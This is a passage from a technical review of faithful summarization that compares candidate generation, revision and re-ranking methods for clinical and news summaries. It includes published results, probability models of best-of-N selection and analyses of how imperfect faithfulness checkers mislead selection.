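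On the actual hospital summaries, the two BERTScore rules produced similar results. Summaries revised under the "Less Abstractive" rule averaged 300 tokens, and the source supported 97.6% of their medical entities. Under the "More Abstractive" rule, the figures were 272 tokens and 96.8%. In the original summaries, the source supported only 60.4% of the entities. Adams and colleagues also tried replacing each unsupported sentence with the most similar source sentence instead of using the editor. The source then supported every entity, but the summaries covered only 19.6% of the entities in the notes, compared with 36.8% under the "Less Abstractive" rule and 35.0% under the "More Abstractive" rule.

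### Other ways to get different candidates

Any language model can produce several outputs without style codes. The standard method is beam search, which builds a text one token at a time and keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts at each step. The finished texts are often nearly identical.

Nucleus sampling draws each token at random from the smallest set of likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.92. Diverse beam search divides the beams into groups and penalises tokens that another group has already chosen at the same position. A group can easily avoid this penalty by using the same words in different positions.

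Adams, Fabbri and colleagues (2023), in *Generating EDU Extracts for Plan-Guided Summary Re-Ranking*, measured how much such candidates differ in content. They generated 16 summaries of each news article and matched each summary to the clauses of the article it drew on. Two summaries based on the same clauses counted as having the same content, even if their wording differed. They also tested their own method, in which one model selects 16 different sets of clauses and a second model writes one summary from each set. An existing model, BRIO, then chose a summary from each group of 16.

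| Source of the 16 candidates | Average number with distinct content | ROUGE-2 of the chosen summary |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 6.3 | 22.0 |
| Nucleus sampling | 9.9 | 23.1 |
| Diverse beam search | 12.7 | 22.9 |
| Separate sets of clauses | 13.0 | 23.8 |

ROUGE-2 measures relevance by counting the pairs of adjacent words a summary shares with a human-written one. The study did not test faithfulness. Only about six of the 16 beam search candidates were real alternatives. Even the clause-based method produced fewer than 16 real alternatives, because the writing model did not always keep to its clauses.

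These results are for CNN/DailyMail. More variety did not always lead to a better choice. On *New York Times* articles, beam search scored 36.6, ahead of nucleus sampling at 36.4 and diverse beam search at 36.1. Adams, Fabbri and colleagues explain the trade-off: candidates should cover different content, since otherwise there is little to gain from choosing, but they should also be good on average, because the model that chooses will not always find the best one. Diverse beam search did well at covering different content, but its later candidates became steadily less relevant.

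Randomness can also directly reduce faithfulness. *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) compared decoding methods on news summaries using four automatic measures of faithfulness. Beam search was the most faithful in nearly every comparison. Nucleus sampling was less faithful than greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Larger beams also raised the score of the best candidate, so a good checker would have had a better candidate to choose.

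Style codes produce different candidates by changing the request, while the decoding method remains beam search. A system built on a prompted model can do the same by changing the instruction. Adams, Fabbri and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5, marking different clauses in an article and asking for a summary of only the marked text. The chosen summaries scored 43.6 on ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap with a reference summary, compared with 42.5 when the 16 candidates came from sampling at a higher temperature and 42.4 when they came from nucleus sampling.

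### Why near-copies are no use

Suppose an editor has a 40% chance of writing a supported revision of some sentence. If it writes ten identical revisions, they are either all supported or all unsupported. Even a perfect checker then ends up with a supported sentence only 40% of the time. If the ten were completely independent, the chance that at least one was supported would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.4)^{10} \approx 0.994$$

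Real candidates fall between these extremes, since the same editor wrote them all from the same context.

The candidates also have to differ in whether the source supports them. "She was given oxygen for her asthma and was better by morning" rewords "She received oxygen for asthma and improved overnight" but repeats every error, so ten such paraphrases would not include a valid correction. Differences in content are useful for producing a more relevant summary, but they help a corrector only if some candidates leave out the unsupported part.

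Varying how much the editor copies is a reasonable way to get such differences, because text that copies more is more often faithful. An editor writing freely may keep the input's errors, but if it stays close to the notes, its text may be clumsy or incomplete. The checker can then look for the least copied version that is still supported. When Adams removed parts of the method one at a time, removing the codes, which also removed the choice among candidates, hurt the final summaries most.

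However, a checker can only choose among the sentences the editor produces. Adams later described this as a limit of the whole approach, since revised references can only be as informative, coherent and faithful as the revision model allows.

### Swapping in names and numbers

*Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) produces candidates by substitution, without an editor that generates text. The method finds names and quantities in a summary that do not appear in the source, and replaces each with one of the same type from the source, such as a date with another date. Each possible replacement gives a candidate, and the original summary is also kept as a candidate.

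In one example, a BART summary said that Ban Ki-moon "was elected for a second term in 2007" as UN Secretary-General. According to the article, he was re-elected on 21 June 2011. The method inserted the correct date but produced the slightly ungrammatical "in 21 June 2011".

These candidates are nearly identical in wording, but they differ in exactly the fact that matters. This makes the choice meaningful but difficult. Chen and colleagues found that models trained on MNLI, a large general-purpose collection of entailment examples, did not choose well between summaries that differed by only a few tokens. They therefore trained their own selector on human-written summaries whose names and quantities all appeared in the source. Each true summary was paired with a version containing a wrong swap. Besides learning to label the two correctly, the selector had to minimise

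$$\max(0,\; \hat y_- - \hat y_+ + \gamma)$$

where $\hat y_+$ is its score for the true summary, $\hat y_-$ its score for the swapped one, and *γ* a chosen margin. The penalty reaches zero only when the true summary leads by at least *γ*, so the selector learns to rank the two as well as to label them.

The method changed 13.3% of the summaries that a BART model wrote for XSum. Another 38.4% either had no unsupported name or quantity, or had a source with nothing of the right type to replace it. For the remaining 48.3%, the selector kept the original.

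Two experts rated 95 of the changed summaries before and after correction.

| Rating | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 23.8% | 59.5% |
| Adds information from outside the source | 71.7% | 9.2% |
| Misrepresents information in the source | 1.7% | 29.1% |

The method removed most of the added information, but for every four summaries that became faithful, about three came to misrepresent the source instead. This kind of error can be harder to notice because every name and number in the summary now appears in the source.

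Some of these errors arose because no candidate was right. One summary reported that Helmut Kohl, the former German chancellor, had died at the age of 87. The number 87 did not appear in the source, and the method replaced it with 39, which did. Kohl was 87 when he died, so the correction turned a true but unsupported statement into a false one. The best correction would have been to leave out his age, but a method that only swaps cannot produce that candidate.

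In another case, a summary said that three fugitives had been arrested. The source never stated the number, but a reader could work it out. The method changed "three" to "two". The original was already supported, so the right candidate was available here, but the selector rejected it.

Style codes more often let the editor drop an unsupported detail, because it rewrites the whole sentence. But they don't protect a sentence that was wrongly marked as unsupported. When Adams and colleagues clean references, they always replace the original with the top-scoring revision, even if the original was supported.

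### Revising repeatedly or merging

The more recent *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) revises one summary repeatedly instead of choosing among parallel candidates. A detector marks the unsupported parts, such as a negative leg ultrasound that nobody documented, and the model rewrites those parts while keeping the rest. The detector then checks the new version. In each round, the model is told which parts to fix, whereas the clinical editor receives only the codes and has to find the errors itself. But a bad rewrite becomes the starting point for the next round, while a system that generates ten candidates can reject a bad one.

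Another option is to combine candidates. FINCH-ZK, from *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025), works without a source document and looks for contradictions between answers sampled from several models. It rewrites only the flagged passages, using a description of each error and the contradicting evidence, then writes an improved answer that draws on all the samples. Merging can bring together good details from different candidates, which choosing a single candidate cannot do. But the merged answer is new text, so it can contain new errors and needs another check.

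The comparison by Adams, Fabbri and colleagues includes SummaFusion, an older system that merges several summaries into one. On XSum, SummaFusion had a ROUGE-2 score of 24.1, compared with 25.1 for BRIO, which chose one summary from a similar set, and 24.6 for the generator's most probable summary.

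## How much does choosing among several candidates improve the result?

A perfect checker would fail only when none of the editor's candidates were supported. With *N* independent candidates, each with probability *p* of being supported, it would succeed with probability $1 - (1 - p)^N$, which gave the earlier figure of 0.994 for ten candidates and *p* = 0.4. Most of the gain comes from the first few candidates. In this example, the second raises the probability of success from 0.4 to 0.64, while the tenth adds only 0.004.

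This formula treats every sentence as equally hard to correct. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), a theoretical study of repeated sampling, lets difficulty vary and shows that if a model can never solve a fraction $\pi_0$ of its problems, its chance of success levels off at $1 - \pi_0$. So if the editor can never correct 30% of sentences, it can correct at most 70%, however many candidates it writes.

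Difficulty can also vary more gradually. The study describes this with a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with two parameters *α* and *β*. If each sentence's success rate comes from such a curve, the chance that all *N* candidates fail is

$$\frac{B(\alpha, \beta + N)}{B(\alpha, \beta)}$$

where *B* is the beta function. The table applies the three formulas to invented cases. In every column, a single candidate succeeds 40% of the time on average. The last column uses *α* = 0.4 and *β* = 0.6, which makes most sentences either very easy or very hard.

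| Candidates | All sentences equally hard | 30% of sentences impossible | Difficulty varies widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.89 |

When a sentence is impossible to correct, an editor can include a candidate copied from the source. A perfect checker could then find an acceptable candidate almost every time. But copying doesn't require an editor, so a fair test has to measure how much choosing improves the result among candidates that copy equally from the source.

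### Correcting a summariser's output

In *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, Adams and colleagues ran a test of this kind on summaries from a model trained on the original, noisy hospital references. They gave the editor each sentence with its aligned context and varied the source code to get several candidates. They then grouped sentences by coverage, to compare only those that copied about the same amount, and measured the share of each group that an entailment checker accepted.

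The paper evaluated the candidates in two ways, once counting all of them and once counting only the top-ranked candidate for each sentence. At the same level of coverage, the checker accepted corrected sentences much more often than the summariser's original sentences. It also accepted the top-ranked candidates far more often than the candidates as a whole. The gap between corrected and original sentences was smaller among those that copied the most, because the checker accepted most of these anyway. The paper plots the results without giving numbers, so the exact size of the gain is unclear.

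The bigger problem is that Adams and colleagues apparently used the same entailment model, SciFive, both to choose the candidates and to score them. The paper describes no other entailment model, and no clinician rated the corrected sentences. If SciFive was used for both, ranking would raise the score even if the model were useless as a checker.

A checker that accepted sentences by coin toss would accept about half of all candidates. But in a group of ten, it would accept at least one 99.9% of the time, and the top-ranked candidate would then always be an accepted one. The plot would show a large gain from ranking, even though the chosen sentences were no better than the rest. SciFive is surely better than a coin toss, so some of the gain is probably real, but we cannot tell how much from this experiment.

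### Retraining a summariser on the chosen revisions

The editor's main purpose was to clean training data, and the evidence for that use is stronger. Adams and colleagues trained the same summariser, a small model for long inputs called Longformer, on several versions of the hospital references. They tested each resulting model on 1,190 hospital stays.

| Training references | Unsupported entities in output | Output sentences entailed | Supported reference entities included |
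|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8% | 48.4% | 48.2% |
| Only references with little unsupported content | 18.4% | 61.6% | 46.9% |
| Unsupported sentences replaced by source sentences | 5.4% | 78.6% | 52.4% |
| Revised, "Less Abstractive" rule | 3.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Revised, "More Abstractive" rule | 5.6% | 76.3% | 57.1% |

Filtering halved the rate of unsupported entities but made the summaries slightly less complete. Revision reduced the rate much further and made the summaries more complete. Two methods designed to keep the original text but limit its influence during training barely helped, with rates of 36.3% and 36.5%.

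The two revised versions came from the same editor and the same ten candidates per sentence, and differed only in the rule for choosing among them. The rule that favours copying gained 7.4 points on entailment and lost 3.1 points on completeness, so the choice of rule affects the summariser trained on the revisions.

A second summariser, based on BART, gave similar results even though it could process only 1,024 tokens of the notes. Its rate of unsupported entities was 38.9% after training on the original references and between 7.3% and 9.1% after training on the three altered versions. The editor's weights were much less useful than its revisions. When the researchers started a summariser from those weights instead of ordinary BART and trained it on filtered data, the rate fell only from 25.6% to 23.0%.

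Adams and colleagues tested which parts of the editor mattered by removing them one at a time, revising the references again, and training a new summariser on the result.

| Version of the editor | Output sentences entailed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Full version, "More Abstractive" rule | 76.3% | |
| Without mismatched sentences and contexts in training | 73.8% | −2.5 |
| Without negative examples | 72.4% | −3.9 |
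| Without ReDRESS corruptions | 72.1% | −4.2 |
| Without style codes, and with one revision per sentence | 62.5% | −13.8 |

The last change lowered the score more than three times as much as any other, and left the editor almost level with simple filtering, which discards bad references and had scored 61.6%. On this measure, nearly all of the editor's advantage over filtering depended on the codes and the choice among candidates.

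Choosing among candidates does not automatically improve the entailment figures, because the selection rule used a different measure. It ranked revisions of the training references by BERTScore precision, with a penalty for copying. The entailment figures come from SciFive's classifications of a new summariser's output for different patients.

However, the last row removes the codes, the extra candidates and the selection all at once. Some of the loss may come from poor control over the size of the edit, the problem the researchers added the codes to fix. To separate the causes, the paper would also need to report results for the editor with codes writing a single revision and the editor without codes writing ten.

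A clinician also rated three summaries for each of ten patients from 1 to 5. Consistency, meaning agreement with the notes, averaged 1.5 for the summariser trained on original references, 3.2 after filtering and 3.5 after revision with the "More Abstractive" rule. The rise from 1.5 is large even for ten patients. Revision's 0.3 advantage over filtering could easily be chance, since ratings of the same system typically varied by about a point between patients.

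Coherence fell from 3.5 with the original references to 2.7 with the revised ones. One summary with the lowest possible rating begins by reporting that air trapped under the skin of the patient's chest has increased slightly since an earlier exam, and only then mentions his broken ribs. Adams and colleagues suspect that coherence fell because each sentence was revised without considering its place in the summary. The selection rule has the same weakness, because it scores each candidate without considering how well it fits the surrounding sentences.

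### Comparing texts that copy equally

Ladhak and colleagues tested selection without an editor. Their candidates were headlines from the four versions of BART described earlier. Three people judged each headline for 200 articles.

The four models also provide the baseline for effective faithfulness. Plotting each model's faithfulness against its coverage gives a control curve, and a system counts as an improvement only if it lies above this curve.

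For example, Loss Truncation, an existing method that ignores training examples to which a model assigns very low probability, raised faithfulness from 83.3% to 87.2%. But it also raised coverage from 76.1% to 79.6%, and the control curve is at about 87.8% faithfulness for that coverage, so the method did not improve on the control. The table makes the same comparison for other systems, using straight lines between the points of the curve.

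| System | Coverage | Faithful | Control curve at same coverage | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART trained on all examples | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| Trained selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |
| Selection by human ratings | 63.6% | 98.0% | 81.1% | +16.9 |

The trained selector is the checker FactCC, which Ladhak and colleagues trained further on their human ratings. Of the four headlines for each article, it selects the one that copies least from the article among those that score above a threshold. The selected headlines copied much less than those of the ordinary BART model and were slightly more faithful. The further training was necessary because the original FactCC did not work well on these headlines. The researchers tested the selector only on examples it had not been trained on.

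The last row is an oracle, a selector that used the human ratings to pick a faithful headline with as little copying as possible. For nearly every article, people accepted at least one of the four headlines in the pool. The trained selector achieved about a seventh of the oracle's gain, so it was limited mainly by its ability to recognise good headlines, not by a lack of them.

Both gains need some caution. The oracle chose and scored headlines with the same ratings, so a mistakenly high rating could both get a headline chosen and raise its score. The trained selector's gain of 2.5 points is small for a sample of 200 articles, although the selector also lay above the curve on a second dataset of how-to articles.

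### Letting a different checker judge

Choosing among several candidates often still improves the result when it is scored by an automatic checker other than the one used to choose, but the gain tends to be smaller and can disappear when the model's usual output is already good. Two studies from 2026 show this by scoring the chosen candidates with several other checkers.

In *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, Wang, Wang and Xu (2026) choose individual sentences instead of whole summaries. A model writes 12 summaries of the same input, and the system pools all their sentences. It then picks three, favouring sentences that share words with the source, get a high score from MiniCheck and do not repeat each other. It puts these in the order of the source passages they most resemble, without rewriting them.

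The table shows how many points the scores changed by, compared with a summary written in the usual way. Multi-News, unlike CNN/DailyMail, contains groups of articles about the same event. PRIMERA is a summariser built for such groups, and Llama-3.1-8B is a small general-purpose model from Meta.

| Measure | BART, CNN/DailyMail | Llama, CNN/DailyMail | PRIMERA, Multi-News | Llama, Multi-News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
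| MiniCheck (also used to choose) | +2.8 | +11.6 | +22.3 | +22.7 |
| FactCC | +4.0 | +4.8 | +8.3 | +15.4 |
| AlignScore | +3.1 | +4.5 | +18.0 | +13.5 |
| FactKB | +1.0 | 0.0 | +3.2 | +7.3 |
| FaithLens | +1.6 | −0.2 | +15.2 | +26.6 |
| ROUGE-1 | −4.9 | −12.6 | −4.4 | −6.6 |

FactCC, AlignScore, FactKB and FaithLens are separate checkers that were not used to choose among the candidates. They use different scales, so the sizes of their gains are not directly comparable. On Multi-News, scores from all four improved for both models. The result for Llama on CNN/DailyMail is much weaker. MiniCheck's own score rose by 11.6 points, but scores from two of the separate checkers did not change significantly, so much of that rise may come from quirks in how MiniCheck scores text. There was also less room for improvement, because Llama's usual summaries already scored about 99 out of 100 on FactKB and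 FaithLens.

The gains may also come partly from copying. Wang and colleagues do not measure how much their chosen sentences copy from the source, and their system is more likely to choose sentences that share words with it. Changing the judge does not solve this problem, because two judges can agree when both give copied text higher scores. Ladhak and colleagues tested three automatic measures of faithfulness, and all of them gave higher scores to models that copied more.

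ROUGE-1 fell for all four systems, so the chosen sentences had less word overlap with the human-written summaries. Llama's ROUGE-2 on CNN/DailyMail fell from 14.8 to 5.2. A drop of that size suggests that the content changed substantially, though the summaries were not necessarily worse, since a good summary can include different facts than the reference does.

Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, add another signal, agreement among a model's own outputs. Their method builds on minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the candidate that agrees best with other samples from the same model. The idea is that an invented detail may appear in one sample but is less likely to appear in most of them. The score of a candidate *y* for a source *s* is

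$$S(y) = w\,Z\!\left(\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} u(y, r)\right) + (1 - w)\,Z\big(c(y, s)\big)$$

Here *R* is a set of 64 extra samples, *u* measures how well the candidate agrees with one of them, and *c* is a checker's score for the candidate against the source. *Z* puts the two parts on the same scale, and *w* is the weight on agreement, 0.75 in the main experiments. The method chooses among 16 candidates.

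The researchers used two source checkers, FENICE and FIZZ, and left out every result in which the same checker was used both to select a candidate and to score it. The table gives FIZZ scores out of 100 on CNN/DailyMail. Scores for the small models are averaged across BART, PEGASUS and T5.

| Candidates | No choice | Chosen by FENICE | FENICE and agreement | Agreement only | Best of 16 according to FIZZ |
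|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, random sampling | 39.4 | 55.8 | 52.4 | 47.3 | 84.2 |
| Small models, diverse beam search | 68.4 | 68.9 | 65.9 | 60.6 | 92.7 |
| Llama-3, random sampling | 25.0 | 31.1 | 28.5 | 24.7 | 55.7 |

Choosing among candidates with FENICE raised the FIZZ score by 16.5 points for randomly sampled summaries from small models and by 6.1 points for Llama-3. With diverse beam search, it added only half a point. FIZZ and FENICE both split a summary into small facts and test each one for entailment, so FIZZ is not a fully independent measure of the improvement.

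Adding agreement lowered the FIZZ score in every row. A model can make the same mistake in most of its samples, and agreement then favours the mistake. Soetedjo and colleagues still prefer the combination because it does better on other measures. The clearest improvements are on MENLI, an entailment measure that compares the chosen summary with a human-written one. But they also use MENLI to calculate agreement, so this evaluation is only partly independent of the selection method.

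Generating better candidates can improve the result more than choosing among them. Using FENICE to choose the best of 16 random samples from the small models gave a score of 55.8, while diverse beam search reached 68.4 without any choosing. The reverse was true on XSum, where choosing among random samples reached 28.8 and diverse beam search without choosing reached 25.1.

The last column is again an oracle, because FIZZ both selects and scores the summaries. FIZZ scored some candidates much higher than the ones FENICE selected, but this does not show that a reader would also judge them better. Neither study tested selection on a leading current model, so it is unknown how much selection would improve such a model's summaries.

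### What readers noticed

Wang and colleagues asked 20 students to compare summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles without telling them which system had produced each one. The students preferred the version built from chosen sentences in 61 cases and the ordinary summary in 26. On a scale from 1 to 5, average consistency with the article rose from 4.03 to 4.47. Relevance rose from 3.71 to 4.34, even though ROUGE had fallen. Coherence fell from 4.42 to 4.36, a much smaller loss than in the hospital summaries. Only one student judged each pair, so the study could not measure agreement between readers. It also did not include Multi-News, where the gains on automatic metrics were largest.

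Readers noticed less improvement in the study by Soetedjo and colleagues, in which three people rated the factuality of summaries of each of 50 CNN/DailyMail articles. The average rating was 4.79 out of 5 without choosing among candidates, 4.87 when choosing by FENICE and agreement, and 4.74 when choosing by agreement alone. The ordinary summaries already scored so high that they had almost no room to improve. They came from BART with diverse beam search, a decoding method for which choosing had not raised the FIZZ score much either.

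In *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025) set a harder task, in which a model reads political opinion articles from the left and the right, then describes one side's view in a single sentence. Llama-3.1-8B wrote nine versions, a different model, Qwen2.5-14B, scored each one for completeness and faithfulness, and the system kept the highest-scoring version.

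Ri and colleagues also used these scores for preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of outputs to favour the better one. Llama wrote new summaries, Qwen scored them, and Llama trained on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring summaries. The researchers repeated this cycle ten times. Human annotators then marked the key points in the articles and summaries and matched them. The table gives the average number of points per summary.

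| Method | Supported points included | Points missed | Unsupported points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One summary | 1.34 | 3.06 | 0.77 |
| Best of nine | 1.54 | 2.88 | 0.74 |
| With preference training | 1.72 | 2.50 | 0.62 |

Choosing the best of nine candidates made the summaries more complete but removed almost none of the unsupported points. The faithfulness score still rose, from about 64% (calculated from these averages) to 67%, because it measures the share of a summary's points that the articles support. Adding supported points raises that share even if every unsupported point stays. Since a corrector's job is to remove errors, the number of unsupported points is more useful than the faithfulness score for judging one.

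Preference training reduced the number of unsupported points and raised faithfulness to 72%. Even this improvement is uncertain, because the number of unsupported points varied widely between summaries, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 0.9. Copying does not explain the improvement, because the summaries from both methods had lower density than the single summaries.

Ri and colleagues also compared choosing among candidates with Self-Refine, a form of self-correction. Annotators found an average of 0.79 unsupported points in the self-corrected summaries, slightly more than in the single summaries. In automatic tests with up to 18 rounds, further self-correction made the summaries more complete but not more faithful.

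### How many candidates are worth generating?

More candidates help most when the usual output is poor. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of summaries per input from 8 to 12, the AlignScore of PRIMERA on Multi-News rose from 67.4 to 71.3. For BART on CNN/DailyMail, it rose only from 94.3 to 94.6.

Soetedjo and colleagues tried between 1 and 64 candidates, choosing by agreement only. On CNN/DailyMail, factuality scores generally rose with the number of candidates. On XSum, they rose up to 32 candidates and then fell. Similarity to the human-written summaries peaked earlier, at 8 candidates on CNN/DailyMail and 16 on XSum. The researchers used 16 candidates in their main experiments. Even with 16, comparing every candidate with 64 extra samples takes 1,024 comparisons per article.

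If the checker were perfect, adding candidates to the pool could never make the result worse. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that a small pool performs almost as well with a real checker as with a perfect one, but that results stop improving once the pool is large because the checker accepts some wrong candidates.

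## What happens when the checker that chooses is wrong?

A checker can reject a supported candidate or accept an unsupported one. Accepting an unsupported one does more harm, because the system then puts it into the text.

Suppose the source supports 40% of an editor's candidates, and the checker accepts 90% of the supported ones and 20% of the unsupported ones. Out of 100 candidates, it accepts 36 of the 40 supported ones and 12 of the 60 unsupported ones. So 36 of the 48 accepted candidates, or 75%, are supported.

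Writing more candidates does not raise this figure. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives an exact formula for a system that picks at random among the accepted candidates. Let *p* be the share of candidates that are supported, *t* the share of supported candidates that the checker accepts, and *f* the share of unsupported ones that it accepts. With *N* candidates, the chance of ending up with a supported one is

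$$\frac{tp}{s}\Big(1-(1-s)^N\Big), \qquad s = tp + f(1-p)$$

where *s* is the chance that the checker accepts any one candidate. The part in brackets is the chance that it accepts at least one of the *N*, and this approaches 1 as the pool grows. The fraction in front, 0.75 in the example, does not depend on *N*, so it is a ceiling.

A better editor can beat this ceiling without any checker. If it writes a supported revision 80% of the time, a single unchecked candidate from it is more likely to be supported than the one the checker chooses from an unlimited supply by the 40% editor. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in short programming tasks, using each task's ordinary tests as the checker and a more thorough set of tests to determine whether a program was correct. Some weaker models could not have matched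 one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of their programs that passed the ordinary tests were wrong.

### When every candidate is wrong

The ceiling of 75% assumes that all sentences are equally hard to correct. If the editor cannot correct a particular sentence, all its candidates are unsupported. The checker would reject a single candidate 80% of the time, and the system could keep the original. Generating ten candidates raises the chance that the checker wrongly accepts at least one from 20% to $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%.

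The table compares two invented cases. In both, the source supports 40% of candidates on average, and the checker has the error rates given above. In the remaining cases, the checker accepts no candidate.

| Candidates | Equally hard: supported edit | Equally hard: unsupported edit | 30% impossible: supported edit | 30% impossible: unsupported edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 12% | 36% | 12% |
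| 3 | 64% | 21% | 56% | 24% |
| 5 | 72% | 24% | 59% | 30% |
| 10 | 75% | 25% | 60% | 37% |

When some sentences are impossible to correct, the share of accepted edits that are supported falls from 75% with one candidate to 62% with ten. The extra candidates mostly help with sentences that are hard for the editor, where an accepted candidate is most likely to be wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports this effect in mathematical problem solving. When human experts re-examined answers a checker had accepted, they found more wrong ones among the problems that had needed more attempts.

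The best number of candidates therefore depends on how much harm a bad edit does. Suppose a supported edit earns one point, an unsupported edit loses one point, and making no edit scores zero. In the case with impossible sentences, three candidates are best, averaging 0.32 points per sentence, compared with 0.24 for one candidate and 0.23 for ten. If an unsupported edit loses two points, ten candidates score below zero, so making no edit would be better. Stroebl and colleagues did this calculation for real programs, with penalties of up to eight times the benefit. The best number of attempts was often five or fewer, and it could be zero for weak models when errors carried a large penalty.

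### When the highest score wins

Many systems keep the accepted candidate with the highest score rather than picking one at random. This adds another problem, since the highest score can mean that the candidate is good or that the checker overrated it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. A larger pool gives the checker more chances to overrate a candidate.

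An inaccurate score does not always lead to a wrong choice. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every candidate. This error doesn't change the ranking, so the checker still chooses the same candidate.

The checker's errors do harm when they put an unsupported candidate at the top of the ranking. Suppose supported candidates score 0.8 and unsupported ones score 0.3, except that one in 20 unsupported candidates gets 0.99 by mistake. If 40% of candidates are supported, the checker badly misjudges only 3% of all candidates. In a pool of $N$ candidates, the highest-scoring one is supported only if the pool contains a supported candidate and no overrated ones. The probability of this is $0.97^N - 0.57^N$.

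| Candidates | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen one is supported | 40% | 73% | 80% | 73% | 40% | 5% |

This system does no better with 30 candidates than with one. Picking at random among the candidates that score above 0.5 would be right 93% of the time in a large pool, because the overrated ones would no longer be chosen automatically.

Quality does not have to rise and then fall like this. Khalaf and colleagues describe three other possible patterns: steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show what decides between them. They rank candidates by score and let *Q*(*u*) be the average true quality at position *u*, where 0 is the bottom of the ranking and 1 the top. The average quality of the chosen candidate is then

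$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

As *N* grows, the weight $N u^{N-1}$ moves towards the top of the ranking. With 64 candidates, the chosen one comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time. A larger pool can therefore lower quality only if *Q* falls somewhere. If errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, *Q* keeps rising and adding candidates keeps helping. If very large errors are common enough, the choice eventually becomes no better than picking at random. It can become worse than random if bad candidates also have the most variable scores.

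Gui and colleagues then looked for such failures in public data, testing 13 scoring models on five tasks with 32 answers per question. In six of the 65 combinations, all involving writing code, the highest-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than the average answer. One of these combinations was most accurate with two candidates and had lost 5.9 percentage points by 32. In three others, choosing from any pool of more than one candidate reduced accuracy, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points. None of the tasks involved checking a text against a source, so the failure rate for entailment checkers could be quite different.

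The same danger exists outside code. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as the number of candidates, $N$, increased. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a worst case in which the loss grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$ times the error of the score, so a pool four times as large can double the loss.

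Whether it is better to choose the highest-scoring candidate or any accepted candidate depends on the task. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from many scoring models gave the right answer for 86% to 93% of problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. Having language models accept or reject each answer gave the right answer for about 81%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, choosing the highest-scoring answer was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% when using a single yes-or-no judgement.

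Adams and colleagues used labels from an entailment checker and broke ties in favour of the candidate with the least copied text. With labels, an overrated candidate does not win automatically. But the tie-break departs from the random choice in the formula, probably for the worse, because an accepted candidate with more new wording is more likely to have been accepted by mistake.

### What raises a score besides support

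Adams tested the effect of copying with clinicians in the fourth chapter of the thesis, which also appeared as *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* (2023). Six clinicians checked each diagnosis, drug, procedure and action in 29 machine-written hospital summaries (245 sentences) against the patient's notes.

The summaries copied 95% of their words, yet the clinicians found mistakes in 18% of the items. They marked 11% as incorrect, 3% as missing important details, and only 4% as absent from the notes. More than half of the incorrect items could have affected the patient's care. One summary copied "Rest" and a reference to an assessment exactly from an earlier note, but the patient was gravely ill by discharge.

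Adams then measured how closely automatic scores followed the clinicians' error rates for each sentence. SciFive, the model that Adams and colleagues had used to choose corrections, had a correlation of 0.450, slightly below the 0.457 for coverage, which only counts copied words. The best existing measure was BARTScore, at 0.539, which scores a sentence by the probability a language model assigns to it given the source. But its advantage also depended partly on copying, and on the quarter of sentences that copied least, the standard version's correlation fell to about 0.30. An editor that rewrites freely produces more of these sentences, and they are the ones for which it most needs a good checker.

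Short and vague text can also pass easily, because it makes few claims that could be wrong. "The patient received treatment" is supported by almost any hospital record. In another experiment in the thesis, automatic faithfulness scores correlated at −0.75 with summary length. Part of this correlation reflects real errors, since the clinicians also found higher error rates later in the summaries.

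Adding text that corrects nothing can raise a checker's score. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) added fixed phrases with no content to summaries. Scores from entailment models and specially trained checkers often rose by more than the difference between a less faithful summariser and a more faithful one. Adding a random source sentence to a faulty summary often raised the score as much as correcting the fault. A re-ranker with this weakness could choose a candidate that keeps the original error and adds a copied clause.

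Ramprasad and Wallace also found that some checkers lower their scores for harmless changes in wording. MiniCheck, for example, often gave a lower score when a sentence about someone being mistaken was reworded to say the person "did not realize" something. A checker used to choose among several rewrites can therefore pick one only because of its phrasing.

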